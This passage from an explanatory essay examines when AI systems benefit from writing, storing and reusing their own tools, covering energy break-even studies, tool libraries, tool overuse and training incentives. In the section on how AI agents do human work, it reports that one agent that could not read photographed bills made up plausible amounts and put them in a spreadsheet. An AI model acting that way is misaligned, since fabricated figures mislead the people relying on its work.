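The break-even point is usually much higher when the new program replaces another program. Two studies measured the energy that language models use to optimise code and compared it with the energy the optimised code saves. In the formula, c becomes the energy used by one run of the old program, p becomes the energy used by one run of the new one, and r is zero.

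*When Faster Isn't Greener* (Coignion, Quinton and Rouvoy, 2025) tested five open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters on 118 programming tasks. It used eight methods, from asking for faster code to an evolutionary search that generates dozens of versions and keeps the best. After four rounds, the average break-even point ranged from 63,586 runs for the best method to 381,912 for the worst.

Saving more energy per run didn't always mean breaking even sooner. DeepSeek-R1-14B, a reasoning model, saved the most when combined with the evolutionary search, cutting the energy per run by about half, but it took 220,324 runs on average to save as much energy as had been used up front. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a smaller model, used short reasoning notes and saved only 13%, but broke even after 24,016 runs.

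The lowest figure came from a single, very inefficient program. DeepSeek-R1-14B and the evolutionary search cut its energy per run from 318 joules to 2.6, and after 74 runs this had saved as much energy as the optimisation used. This implies that the optimisation used about 23,000 joules. The average for that model and method was about 189,000 joules, which would have taken 600 runs to recover at the same saving per run.

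These averages make optimisation look better than it was, because Coignion and colleagues excluded every program whose new version used more energy than the old one. Depending on the method, 20% to 27% of the correct new versions were no improvement. More rounds often made the outcome worse. Going from two rounds to four raised the evolutionary search's energy use per result from 10.2 to 18.2 watt-hours, while the average energy saving fell from 34% to 21%. The break-even point rose from about 65,000 runs to 139,000, so by the resource balance principle the search should have stopped earlier.

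In the second study, *Green Code or Costly Code?*, Emami, Weigell and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison, between model-written programs and top-rated human solutions to 1,000 programming puzzles. They tested 11 open models with 3 to 35 billion parameters, each with four settings. Each model wrote a solution and then revised it five times, using measurements of which lines took the most time and memory.

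In 42 of the 44 combinations, the final programs used 4% to 886% more energy per run than the human-written ones, so they have no break-even point. In 24 combinations, they also used more energy than the model's own first drafts. Emami and colleagues attribute much of this increase to the procedure, which accepted any revision that passed the tests without checking whether it saved energy.

The two exceptions needed 3.4 million and 64 million runs to break even. Each figure is the energy used for all 1,000 programs divided by the energy saved in one run of an average program. If all the programs run equally often, each has to run about 3,400 or 64,000 times to break even, in the same range as many of the results from Coignion and colleagues. The second exception is weak evidence of success because that model solved only 4.8% of the puzzles.

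The human solutions were a demanding standard because they came from the best entries on a competitive programming site. The comparison also left out the effort of writing them. The puzzles called for short Python programs that finish in under a second, so there was little energy to save on each run. All the models in both studies were small. Larger models may write more efficient code, though they also use more energy per token.

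Neither study measured what happens when a program replaces model calls. Suppose the same energy went into writing a program that replaces a 500-token answer, which takes about 500 joules at one joule per token. The combination that used the most energy in the study by Coignion and colleagues, 189,000 joules, would break even after about 380 uses instead of 220,324. The method that used the least, an average of about 3,900 joules, would need eight. Optimising an existing program can still save energy overall if the program runs constantly, as kernels do, and fewer runs are needed to break even when coding agents use less energy.

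## Storing, finding and reusing self-written tools

A tool can't reach its break-even point if the system never finds it again, so the system needs a way to find the tools it has saved. The care home's timesheet function already has a name, say shift_hours, and a short description. Ordinary software indexes the description, usually with an embedding model, a network that turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a later task needs to calculate hours worked, the model writes a short query, and the software returns the tools whose lists are closest to the query's.

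The model can also combine tools. A payroll function, for example, might call shift_hours and multiply the result by an hourly rate. Over time the library collects near-duplicates, such as a second function for times written "10pm-6am". The model can merge these with the originals and delete tools that no task uses. All of this takes computation, as does searching the library, even when the search finds nothing.

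### The utility problem

AI researchers met this difficulty in the 1980s. PRODIGY was a planning program that solved problems such as stacking blocks by searching through possible moves. It used the problems it solved to derive control rules for which moves to prefer or skip next time. But it had to test its rules at every position, and with enough rules it could become slower than before it had learned anything. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, stated that rules are useful only if they save more time in total than the program spends testing whether they apply. Researchers called the failure to meet this condition the utility problem.

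Francis and Ram, in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, turn the condition into an inequality. In slightly simplified notation, learned rules slow the program down when

C′ × cK > (C − C′) × R

Here C is the number of positions the program searches without rules, and C′ is the number it searches with them. R is the computation needed to look up the possible moves at one position, K is the number of rules, and c is the computation needed to test one rule.

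Suppose a program has K rules that cut its search from 1,000 positions to 200. Looking up moves takes 1 millisecond per position, and testing a rule takes 0.01 milliseconds. The rules save 800 milliseconds of lookups, but testing all of them at each of the 200 positions takes 2K milliseconds, so the program loses time if it has more than 400 rules. Better rules raise this limit but don't remove it. If the solution has 20 moves, even perfect rules leave 20 positions to visit. They save 980 milliseconds and take 0.2K milliseconds to test, so the program loses time beyond 4,900 rules.

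The limit is much higher if the program searches its memory only once per problem. Francis and Ram make this point about case-based systems, which retrieve one past solution and adapt it. With the numbers above, a single pass through K stored items takes 0.01K milliseconds, so the library could grow to 80,000 items before the search cancelled a saving of 800 milliseconds.

Minton's remedy was to have PRODIGY estimate how much time each rule saved and how much time it took to use, and discard the rules that took more time than they saved. Zito-Wolf's *Book Review* (1991) of Minton's book on the system reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of its rules and then ran two to three times faster than without learning, close to its speed with rules that people had written. Zito-Wolf also notes that the estimates are flawed because they can attribute to useless rules some of the savings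 that good rules produced.

### DreamCoder and Voyager

*DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that builds a library of functions while it learns to write programs. It alternates between solving tasks and two "sleep" phases. In one phase, it turns code from its solutions into new, more general functions. In the other, it trains a neural network on invented tasks to predict which functions a new task will need. The designers applied it to eight domains.

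A simplified count shows why both phases matter. If a program consists of eight calls, each to one of 20 functions, there are 20^8, or about 26 billion, possible programs. If a new function replaces four of those calls, the program needs only five, each to one of 21 functions, so there are about 4 million possibilities. But for an eight-call task that doesn't need the new function, adding it raises the number of candidates by 48%, to 21^8. The network helps offset this increase by directing the search towards functions that the task probably needs.

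*Voyager* (2023) used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft by writing programs for its tasks. The system kept a library of the programs that worked and retrieved them for later tasks. When the researchers removed the library, progress levelled off in the later stages. Minecraft suits a library unusually well because its tasks build on each other. A player needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond, and needs a stone pickaxe and a furnace to get the iron.

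### Counting actual reuse

A system with a library may score well for reasons unrelated to the library. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) therefore counted how often two mathematical systems reused what they had stored.

LEGO-Prover writes proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks every step, and stored more than 20,000 lemmas, or small intermediate results. Only 1,233 of them appeared in the prompts for its final, successful attempts, and one appeared word for word in two solutions. The number rises to six if we include lemmas that kept their name but not their wording. TroVE writes Python functions for competition mathematics. Its libraries ended up with 15 functions, and over 3,201 test questions it reused two of them in correct solutions, three times in all. One checks whether a number is prime and the other whether it is a perfect square, and a model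 can easily write either from scratch.

The researchers then looked for what had raised the scores. TroVE makes 15 attempts at each question, five of them with functions from the library, and picks its answer largely by majority vote. When they replaced those five with attempts that ignored the library, accuracy on number problems rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. For LEGO-Prover, they gave each problem a separate memory so that no lemma could be shared between problems. The system solved only one problem fewer out of 12. The researchers suggest that voting and the correction of failed attempts produced most of the gains. In a follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) ask researchers to give the system without a library the same computing budget in future comparisons.

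These experiments used weak models (GPT-4o-mini and a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama), and the LEGO-Prover test was small. The researchers also suspect that the questions given to TroVE had little in common beyond what Python's standard libraries already cover. *SkillCraft* (2026) argues that an agent has little reason to build anything reusable if a few basic tool calls solve a task. SkillCraft's own tasks therefore repeat the same structure many times.

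Newer models reuse their tools far more often. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave two models a command line for office work, with and without a folder that kept their tools from one task to the next. When the models had the folder, the prompts also encouraged them to write reusable tools. The tasks came from TheAgentCompany, which has 174 tasks in a simulated software company, and APEX-Agents, which has 480 in banking, consulting and law.

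| Tasks and model | Tools written | Used in later tasks | Score (%), without and with folder | Tokens per task, without and with folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 21 | 12 | 69.4, 67.1 | 264,000, 249,000 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 12 | 6 | 67.1, 66.4 | 377,000, 436,000 |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 32 | 14 | 48.5, 46.9 | 215,000, 237,000 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 | 44.6, 45.9 | 176,000, 228,000 |

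The models used 42 of the 75 tools in later tasks, but the folder made no detectable difference to the scores and increased token use in three of the four cases. Stored tools weren't more reliable either. On APEX-Agents, 80.1% of GPT-5.5's calls to them succeeded, compared with 86.2% of its freshly written commands. One likely reason the folder didn't help is that new code takes these models few tokens to write. Their typical command on APEX-Agents had only 12 lines, so a stored version could save little.

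A tool can also be worth writing for a single task. *CUAWright* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol saved 776 executable files while doing a set of desktop computer tasks, and ran 192 of them, about a quarter, more than once. In one task, it had to find medical records among the files on a desktop. It wrote a tool to combine all the images into one, which it then read instead of opening each one separately.

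Leaving earlier work in the model's context is a simpler alternative to keeping a library. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sequences of 100 related tasks in fields such as law, finance and healthcare. After each task, the agent saw how it had done and could write or revise skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions that may also contain scripts, so the term is broader than "tool".

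In three of the fields, the researchers compared three set-ups with GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.7. Agents that started afresh on every task scored 0.469 on average, out of a maximum of 1. Agents that kept the earlier tasks and feedback in context but couldn't write skills scored 0.585, and agents that also kept a skill library scored 0.582. The library tended to help when the answer had to match exactly and to hurt on open-ended questions. These scores don't account for the computation needed to reread a long context, where a library could have an advantage.

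The study also found that GPT-4o, the oldest of the three models it tested, stored more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often.

### Finding the right tool

A model's library has the same kind of running cost as PRODIGY's rules, except that the cost is in tokens. Suppose each description takes 50 tokens, a suitable tool saves 10,000 tokens, and three tasks in ten have a suitable tool. If the harness puts all K descriptions into the prompt, the library saves tokens only when

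0.3 × q × 10,000 > 50K

where q is the chance that the model picks the right tool. This chance falls as the library grows. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which models chose correctly 96% to 98% of the time from 16 to 32 skills, but only 64% of the time from 256. The table applies those rates to the example.

| Tools | Chance of picking the right one | Average tokens saved per task | Tokens spent on descriptions |
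|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 96% | 2,880 | 1,600 |
| 64 | 92% | 2,760 | 3,200 |
| 128 | 78% | 2,340 | 6,400 |
| 256 | 64% | 1,920 | 12,800 |

A larger library would probably suit more tasks. But a library of 256 tools would take 12,800 tokens to describe and save only 6,400 per task, even if every task had a suitable tool. If a search returns only the five closest descriptions, they take 250 tokens regardless of the library's size.

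Searching a skill library can use fewer tokens than loading all of it, but the savings vary widely. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) compared loading a whole library with a search that also follows the dependencies between skills. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the search cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's token use from 1.5 million to 27,000 and raised its success rate from 89.3% to 97.9%. On a set of harder professional tasks, it cut tokens by only 11%, and the average score rose from 25.0% to 31.0%. A plain similarity search scored 19.3% on those tasks, which was worse than loading the whole library.

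Models also often use no skill when a suitable one is available. *Skill-Use* (2026) put one suitable skill into libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills. Performance dropped most between 1 and 10, mostly because models called no skill rather than the wrong one. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) found the same pattern as libraries grew, and hiding the descriptions of irrelevant skills largely restored the use of skills. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), performance fell substantially when agents had to pick the right skills from among distracting ones.

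### Skills written by people and by models

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help on 87 professional tasks with automatic tests. Human-written skills raised the average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and harness from 33.9% to 50.5%. Short, focused skills helped most, while the longest and most comprehensive ones added only 0.7 percentage points.

For three combinations, the researchers also had the model write its own skills. One session read the task and wrote skills without solving it, and a fresh session then attempted the task with those skills. The table gives pass rates in percent.

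| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written skills | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Bad advice explains only part of the loss. Li and colleagues examined a small sample of runs. In ten of the twelve that used Codex or Gemini CLI, the second session never opened the skills. In one Claude Code run, writing the skill used up the time for the task. *SoK* (2026), another survey, reports a loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark. The benchmark changed between versions, so the larger loss doesn't show that newer models write worse skills.

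The test also provides little evidence about long-term reuse, which requires a library to help with tasks that nobody has seen yet. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the model writes each skill after seeing a task and immediately uses it on that same task.

Revision greatly improves the skills that models write. *Skill∞* (2026) starts from a generic skill and improves it repeatedly. On SkillsBench, the resulting skills gave a pass rate of 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for skills written by people, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for skills that the model wrote without this process. So models can write skills at least as useful as people's, if they can test and revise them. The comparison somewhat favours the revised skills, because the process fits them to particular tasks, while Li and colleagues required people to write skills for a whole class of problems.

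### Merging and deleting

Tools written for single questions pile up quickly. *ToolLibGen* (2025) used GPT-5 to extract Python functions from worked answers to 103,000 mathematics questions, which produced 175,000 tools. Many overlapped, and names could mislead. For example, two functions might both be called "get_root" when one solves quadratic equations and the other trigonometric ones. As the collection grew, searches found the right tool less often.

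The method merges such tools in three steps:

1. A model sorts the tools into narrow topics.
2. For each topic, it plans a few general functions that cover what the separate tools do, and writes the code.
3. A reviewer, also a model, has a solver try the original questions with the new functions. If something is missing, it sends the code back, up to three times.

The review matters because a single pass often leaves out some of the original tools' abilities. Merging reduced the 175,000 mathematics tools to 8,900. On a separate set of science, mathematics and medical questions, GPT-4.1 answered 57.1% correctly without tools, 57.2% with the unmerged tools and 60.6% with the merged ones. The unmerged tools barely helped, and the gain from merging is modest for a process that needed at least one model call for each of the original questions.

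*Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) describes another system, UCT, which has a much smaller library of 207 tools in seven categories. The paper reports better results with UCT than with plain reasoning for every model tested.

Deleting tools can help even if they all work. In experiments with a program that learned to search, Markovitch and Scott, in *The Role of Forgetting in Learning*, found that most of what it had learned made it perform worse, although the knowledge was correct and came from similar problems. Deleting items at random sometimes improved performance substantially. The value of an item also depended on what else the program knew. How often a tool is used is therefore an imperfect guide to whether to delete it, since a frequently used tool may duplicate a better one and a rarely used tool may save a lot of work each time.

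### Ageing and shared errors

A tool that was correct when the model wrote it can become wrong without any change to its code. Suppose the care home's software starts adding breaks to each line, as in "Amira 09:00-17:30, break 12:00-12:30". If shift_hours reads the first two times and ignores the rest, it still returns 8.5 hours, although Amira worked 8. The output is still described as hours worked, so a model that relies on the description has no reason to look at the code.

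Every tool that calls shift_hours then repeats the mistake. The payroll, the overtime report and the staffing plan all overstate Amira's hours by the same amount, so comparing them with each other doesn't reveal the error. The risk grows with the number of dependencies. If each of fifty tools independently has a 99% chance of still being correct, the chance that all fifty are correct is 61%.

Li and colleagues found a case of a single assumption spreading in this way. A self-written skill for calculating the mass of a scanned object stated that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres, and its script converted the units accordingly. In both runs that used the script, the agent accepted this without question and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000 according to the test. The assumption was defensible, since the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the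 millimetre reading as well.

There is less evidence on how whole libraries age. *SkillOps* (2026) tested libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills, with a greater share of skills deliberately damaged in the larger libraries. One method's success rate fell by about four percentage points for every 1,000 skills added, while those of three others hardly changed. The effect of damage therefore seems to depend on how the system chooses and checks its skills, although deliberate damage is only a rough substitute for years of real use.

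Saved tests catch mistakes that a model introduces when it edits or merges tools, but not the problem with breaks, because the saved timesheet lines are in the old format and still pass. To find that problem, the model has to work out some recent lines itself and compare its results with the function's. At 100 tokens a line, checking ten lines a month takes 1,000 tokens. That is a small share of what the function saves for a care home with thousands of lines a month, but a fifth of what it saves for one with 50.

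## Whether models write tools without being told to

Most of the systems described so far used a prompt or a fixed procedure to make the model write code. Their results are good evidence that models can write tools, but weak evidence of how often a model that can write a tool does so without being asked.

Ordinary training does little to encourage a model to write tools that save computation. A language model first learns to predict the next token of existing text, and this training doesn't penalise it for later answering in 500 tokens instead of 50. Further training usually rewards correct answers, while the company or the user pays for the tokens. Unless a developer also penalises token use during training, a model may write code because people do so in similar situations, or because code makes a correct answer more likely, but not because code saves computation.

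### Calling tools too often and too seldom

Most studies measure inclination with a tool that the researchers supply, because calls to it are easy to count. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on 4,000 arithmetic problems. Each model first tried every problem ten times without a calculator. The researchers counted the calculator as unnecessary for a model on a given problem only if all ten of its answers were right. They then offered the calculator and recorded which problems each model used it on.

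| Model | Used it when necessary | Used it when unnecessary | Wrong choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% of 578 | 45% of 3,422 | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% of 834 | 15% of 3,166 | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% of 1,623 | 14% of 2,377 | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% of 2,085 | 31% of 1,915 | 54.0% |

Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator more often on problems it could solve without it than on those it couldn't. Qwen3-8B also overused the calculator, but on factual questions with a search tool, it skipped necessary searches more often than it made unnecessary ones.

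Larger models differ just as widely. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested models on school mathematics problems with a Python interpreter as the tool, so every call was a short program the model had written. A problem counted as easy for a model if it got at least half of eight attempts right without the interpreter, and as hard otherwise. GPT-5.2 made 0.10 calls per easy problem and 0.20 per hard one, Gemini 3 Pro made 0.86 and 0.88, and Claude Haiku 4.5 made 0.44 and 0.33. The choice of model mattered much more than the difficulty of the problem. Most models also did worse on easy problems when they had the interpreter, with Gemini falling from 98.0% to 86.5%. Part of that drop is a selection effect, because problems counted as easy only if the model had already done well on them.

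A model can search about as often as it should but on the wrong questions. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe people and things mentioned in real chat logs. GPT-5.5 searched the web for 32% of them, close to the 39% for which searching improved the answer. Yet it scored 0.85, the same as without any searches. Picking the better of its answers with and without searching each time, after seeing both scores, would have given 0.94. No real system could choose that way, so some of the gap is luck.

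All three studies judge calls by the quality of the answer, not by the computation used, so their rates of overuse don't measure wasted computation. If a model could reliably multiply two 20-digit numbers in 500 tokens of text, a 50-token call would count as unnecessary by the first study's definition, although it uses a tenth of the tokens. A call to add 12 and 7 is wasteful by either standard, but some of the calls counted as overuse may have saved tokens.

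### Recognising the need and acting on it

A model might misuse tools because it has no information about when it needs them, or because it has the information but doesn't act on it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (May 2026), Sun, Liu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 kinds of task in three groups: calculations that may be too large to do in text, facts that the model may not have learned, and procedures that may be too long to follow reliably. Each kind has easy, medium and hard versions. An easy task might ask for the output of print(2+3), and a hard one for the result of a program that loops 20 times.

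The researchers tested six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. On the 2,250 test tasks that needed at most one step with a tool, the models made between 2,100 and 4,400 tool calls by default. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks alone.

Changing the prompt did little to improve these choices. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" reduced calls by an average of 0.06 per task. Telling them that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly cut 0.46 calls per task, but accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points on easy tasks and 11.1 on hard ones. Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting sometimes made results much worse. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it said it would call a tool but didn't produce a valid call.

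The researchers then looked for the missing information in the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between a network's layers. They made each model answer without tools and labelled each task by whether the model succeeded. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a linear probe on 900 tasks to predict the labels from it. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers and converts it to a probability.

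On the test tasks, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for the six models. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe would score the first higher 89% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe also worked for the Llama models that had almost stopped making valid calls when asked to reason first.

The title's claim that models "already know" goes somewhat further than this result, because a probe can find information that the network never uses for the decision. The information may also be crude, since hard tasks contain enormous numbers and invented names while easy ones contain small numbers and famous facts. But the probe scored between 0.83 and 0.96 within single difficulty levels, so it wasn't just separating easy tasks from hard ones.

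The researchers also used the probe's prediction to improve the model's behaviour. They chose the opening words of its reply according to the prediction, either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or a sentence saying it needed a tool, and the model continued from there. This reduced tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The best prompting method with similar accuracy reduced calls by only 4.2%.

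Cheng, Fan and colleagues found a similar gap. They trained one probe to predict whether a model needed the tool and another to predict whether the model would call it. In the late layers, just before the answer, the two probes relied on nearly unrelated directions in the hidden state. Most wrong choices arose between recognising the need and acting on it. But the need was much harder to read from the hidden states on factual questions than on arithmetic, so the finding may not extend to every kind of tool.

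### What can produce the habit

Models probably learn to write tools partly from human examples, since the text they learn from contains many scripts that people wrote for repetitive jobs. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), four agent set-ups did 16 work tasks, including data analysis, writing and logo design. The agents could use a mouse and keyboard, yet their program-use rate was 93.8%. For example, one drew a web page's graphics with a Python image library, where a person would typically use a design program.

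This is strong evidence that models are inclined to use code, but the alternative to code was clicking through an interface, not answering in text. The study also didn't test where the habit came from. Code in the training data would naturally explain it for engineering tasks, but the habit was just as visible in design tasks. The researchers suggest that models may be better at editing symbols than images. Code was not always a sensible choice. When one agent couldn't read the amounts on photographed bills, it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet.

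Reinforcement learning has a clearer effect, because researchers can watch behaviour change during training. In this method, a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a Python interpreter and rewarded only correct answers. Its calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. They explain the increase with a condition for when a call raises the expected reward:

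R × (P_tool − P_direct) > λ × (C_tool − C_direct)

R is the reward for a correct answer, P the chance of getting one, C the cost of each method, and λ the reward lost per unit of cost. If training ignores cost, λ is zero, and even a tiny gain in accuracy justifies a tool call. But if writing a program would save 90% of the tokens and leave accuracy unchanged, both sides of the condition are zero, so this training gives the model no reason to write it.

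In a further experiment, models made far fewer calls when each call was penalised. A correct answer earned 1 point minus 0.05 per call, and a wrong one earned −1. Under this scoring, a model that is right 90% of the time without a call gains from making one only if that raises its accuracy above about 92.3%. On three benchmarks, average calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 2.8 to 1.1 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less in either direction.

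The effect of a penalty depends on whether it applies to calls, tokens or time. A penalty per call discourages models from using programs, even those that would save computation. A penalty per token or per second should encourage them to use a program whenever it is shorter or faster than working in text. For the 20-digit multiplication, a penalty per call favours 500 tokens of written working over the 50-token program, while a penalty per token favours the program. The experiment with the 0.05-point penalty supports only the prediction about calls, since it did not penalise the model's own tokens.

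Training on examples has had mixed results. Sun and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on up to 6,000 examples did not consistently reduce tool calls. Zeng and colleagues had more success by pairing a model's own answers and training it to prefer the one with few calls over the one with many. This cut calls by 82.8% for a model that reinforcement learning had led to use the interpreter heavily, but by only 22.7% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose slightly for both models.

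### Offering a shell

A harness can also encourage a model to write code by giving it a shell, a program that runs typed commands. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave seven models a shell and a file editor for tasks outside programming. One task was to write three sentences about medieval history with equal numbers of characters and no words in common. The model wrote a script that searched combinations of candidate sentences and found 363 solutions. For a chemistry question, a model installed software that converts compound names into molecular structures.

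The system prompt encouraged the models to compute with programs rather than in text, so these cases are not fully spontaneous tool-writing. Ability also mattered, as computation made up 12.5% of the stronger models' steps but only 2.9% for the weakest model, Qwen3-4B, which took almost twice as many steps. After reinforcement learning in the same environment, Qwen3-4B's share rose to 7.2% and its average number of steps fell from 23.7 to 7.0. The tasks were about reading documents and training rewarded only the final answer, so the model learned to use programs more without any direct reward for it.

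Models often used more tokens with a shell. DeepSeek-V3.2 used 3,600 tokens per chemistry question without the shell and 22,000 with it, and its score rose by only 1.1 percentage points. The large savings came on long documents, which the researchers stored as files so that the model could search them instead of reading them in full. On these tasks, Qwen3-Coder went from 102,900 tokens to 12,900, while its score dropped slightly. On the other five subjects combined, DeepSeek used about 2.4 times as many tokens with the shell as without it.

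### Tools written during a task

Explicit instructions can prompt a model to write more elaborate tools. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with only a shell and repairs faults in real software projects. The initial prompt explains how to save a script as a tool, and that the tool can serve any purpose and need not be general. After every step, the system sends the model a short message to review its work and consider whether a new tool would help.

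Some of the resulting tools improve on ordinary commands. The standard editing command sed gives no warning if the text it should replace isn't in the file, so a failed edit can go unnoticed. One editor written by the model reports the failure. Another tool prints library records stored in the MARC format as readable text. This tool would have been hard to plan before examining the fault it was written to help fix.

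The researchers tested the instructions separately with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 faults.

| Set-up | Faults repaired | Tools written per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Shell only | 31 | 0 |
| Shell and initial instruction | 32 | 2.92 |
| Shell, initial instruction and reminders | 38 | 3.28 |

The model could have saved scripts using the shell alone, yet the researchers list no custom tools for that set-up. If they counted scripts there the same way, the model was able to write tools but not inclined to. The table is weaker evidence that tools caused the improvement. The initial instruction produced nearly three tools per fault but only one more repair, while the reminders added few tools but six more repairs. Stopping to reflect may have helped regardless of the tools, and six faults out of 50 is a small difference.

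On the full benchmark of 500 faults, the complete system raised the share repaired from 70.6% to 75.4% and the average cost per fault from $0.56 to $0.68. With GPT-5, the share rose from 65.0% to 68.4% and the average cost fell by one cent. Writing tools during a task therefore mainly increased the number of repairs rather than lowering their cost. With GPT-5-Nano, a much weaker model, the share fell from 44% to 14% on the set of 50 because the model misunderstood the tools' purpose and often got stuck in a loop.

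Some products let a model write a script that combines many calls to existing tools, as in the travel-budget example. Without a script, the model has to run again after each call to read the result. A script that makes 20 calls avoids at least 19 of those rounds. Anthropic reports in its post on advanced tool use that such scripts cut average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on one internal test of finding information rose from 25.6% to 28.5%. The reduction in tokens is much smaller than the orders-of-magnitude reductions possible for pure calculation, probably because the model still has to read and judge much of what it finds. Anthropic advises against using the feature for single calls and quick lookups, where the benefit is unlikely to justify the extra step.

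These scripts are throwaway code, unlike the tools in a library, so each must be useful enough within a single task to justify the tokens used to write it. Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after working on each fault, and Xia and colleagues leave saving them to future work. Frequent scripting is therefore only weak evidence that a model would build a lasting set of tools.

### The argument from economising

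There is a more general argument that capable systems will write tools without special training. Computation is useful for almost any goal, so a system that pursues goals well should avoid wasting it. If a program can do a job with a thousandth of the computation, the system can use the rest for something else. Omohundro's resource balance principle is a formal version of this idea. The conclusion depends on several conditions that current models often don't meet.

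A model has no reason to save tokens unless writing more of them counts against it, as the condition with λ = 0 shows. A hard limit can provide a reason. Live-SWE-agent stops after 250 steps or $3 per fault, so a model that wastes steps may fail to finish. But telling a model about a limit doesn't ensure that it economises well. When Wu and colleagues restricted the number of tool calls, models often exceeded the limit and gave too little priority to the questions where a call would help most.

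The system also has to foresee repetition. This is easy when all 3,000 timesheet lines are in one folder, but much harder when the smaller care home sends 50 lines a month and each request goes to a model with no memory of the last. Processing a month's lines directly takes 5,000 tokens and writing the function takes 30,000, so direct work is the sensible choice for each request considered alone. Over a year, however, direct work takes 60,000 tokens, almost twice the 31,200 needed to write the function in the first month and directly process the 2% of lines it hands back.

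Finally, the system must be allowed to keep what it writes, which is usually the developer's decision. If the harness deletes the model's files after each task, the model can't reuse a function next month, even if it expects to do the same job again. In Anthropic's feature, developers must also mark each existing tool that scripts may call, and the model can't combine the others in code even if that would save computation.

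## Tasks with no known short program, and small trained models as tools

Some tasks have no rules that anyone can state, so a model can't write a function like shift_hours for them. Most people recognise a tree in a photograph at a glance, but can't write down how they do it. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels reaches a program as three million numbers, and no single number shows whether the photograph contains a tree. A rule that looks for a brown column with a green mass above it misses a birch in winter, a fir whose branches reach the ground and most trees in fog, and it accepts a brown lamp post in front of a hedge. Extra rules for those cases have exceptions too.

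The necessary knowledge is large and irregular. Suppose the answer depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the tree has leaves, whether it is dark and whether something hides the trunk. About 20 rules would be enough if each condition changed the picture independently, but if the effect of each depends on all the others, the program may need a separate rule for each of the 2^20 (about a million) combinations. Real photographs have some regularity, because otherwise no network could learn about trees from a sample, but nobody has reduced it to a short list of rules.

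Judging the tone of a letter is a similar task. "Thank you for your prompt attention" is polite after one day and probably sarcastic after six weeks. Checking for angry words wouldn't catch the difference, and a rule about dates would fix only this phrase. Nobody has proved that tasks like these have no short program, but the best programs known for them are trained networks, which store the knowledge in millions or billions of parameters.

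### The bitter lesson

AI researchers spent decades writing such rules. The computer scientist Richard Sutton looked back on their efforts in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin. The main reason, in Sutton's view, is that computation keeps getting cheaper. The lesson rests on four historical observations:

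1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into AI systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning to exploit more computation.

One of Sutton's examples is computer vision, where early programs looked for edges or cylinder-like shapes. Modern networks do much better, although their designers build in little beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in the image. Because the world is endlessly complex, Sutton recommends building in only methods that can find knowledge about it. He wants AI systems that can make discoveries, rather than systems that contain what people have already discovered.

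In his essay, Sutton warns against knowledge that people put in by hand. A self-written tool is also fixed knowledge in the form of code, but a model that writes a function, tests it and revises it is searching for a solution, which is much closer to what Sutton recommends. His argument is also compatible with ordinary code, since search and learning are themselves programs. The chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search and used little learning.

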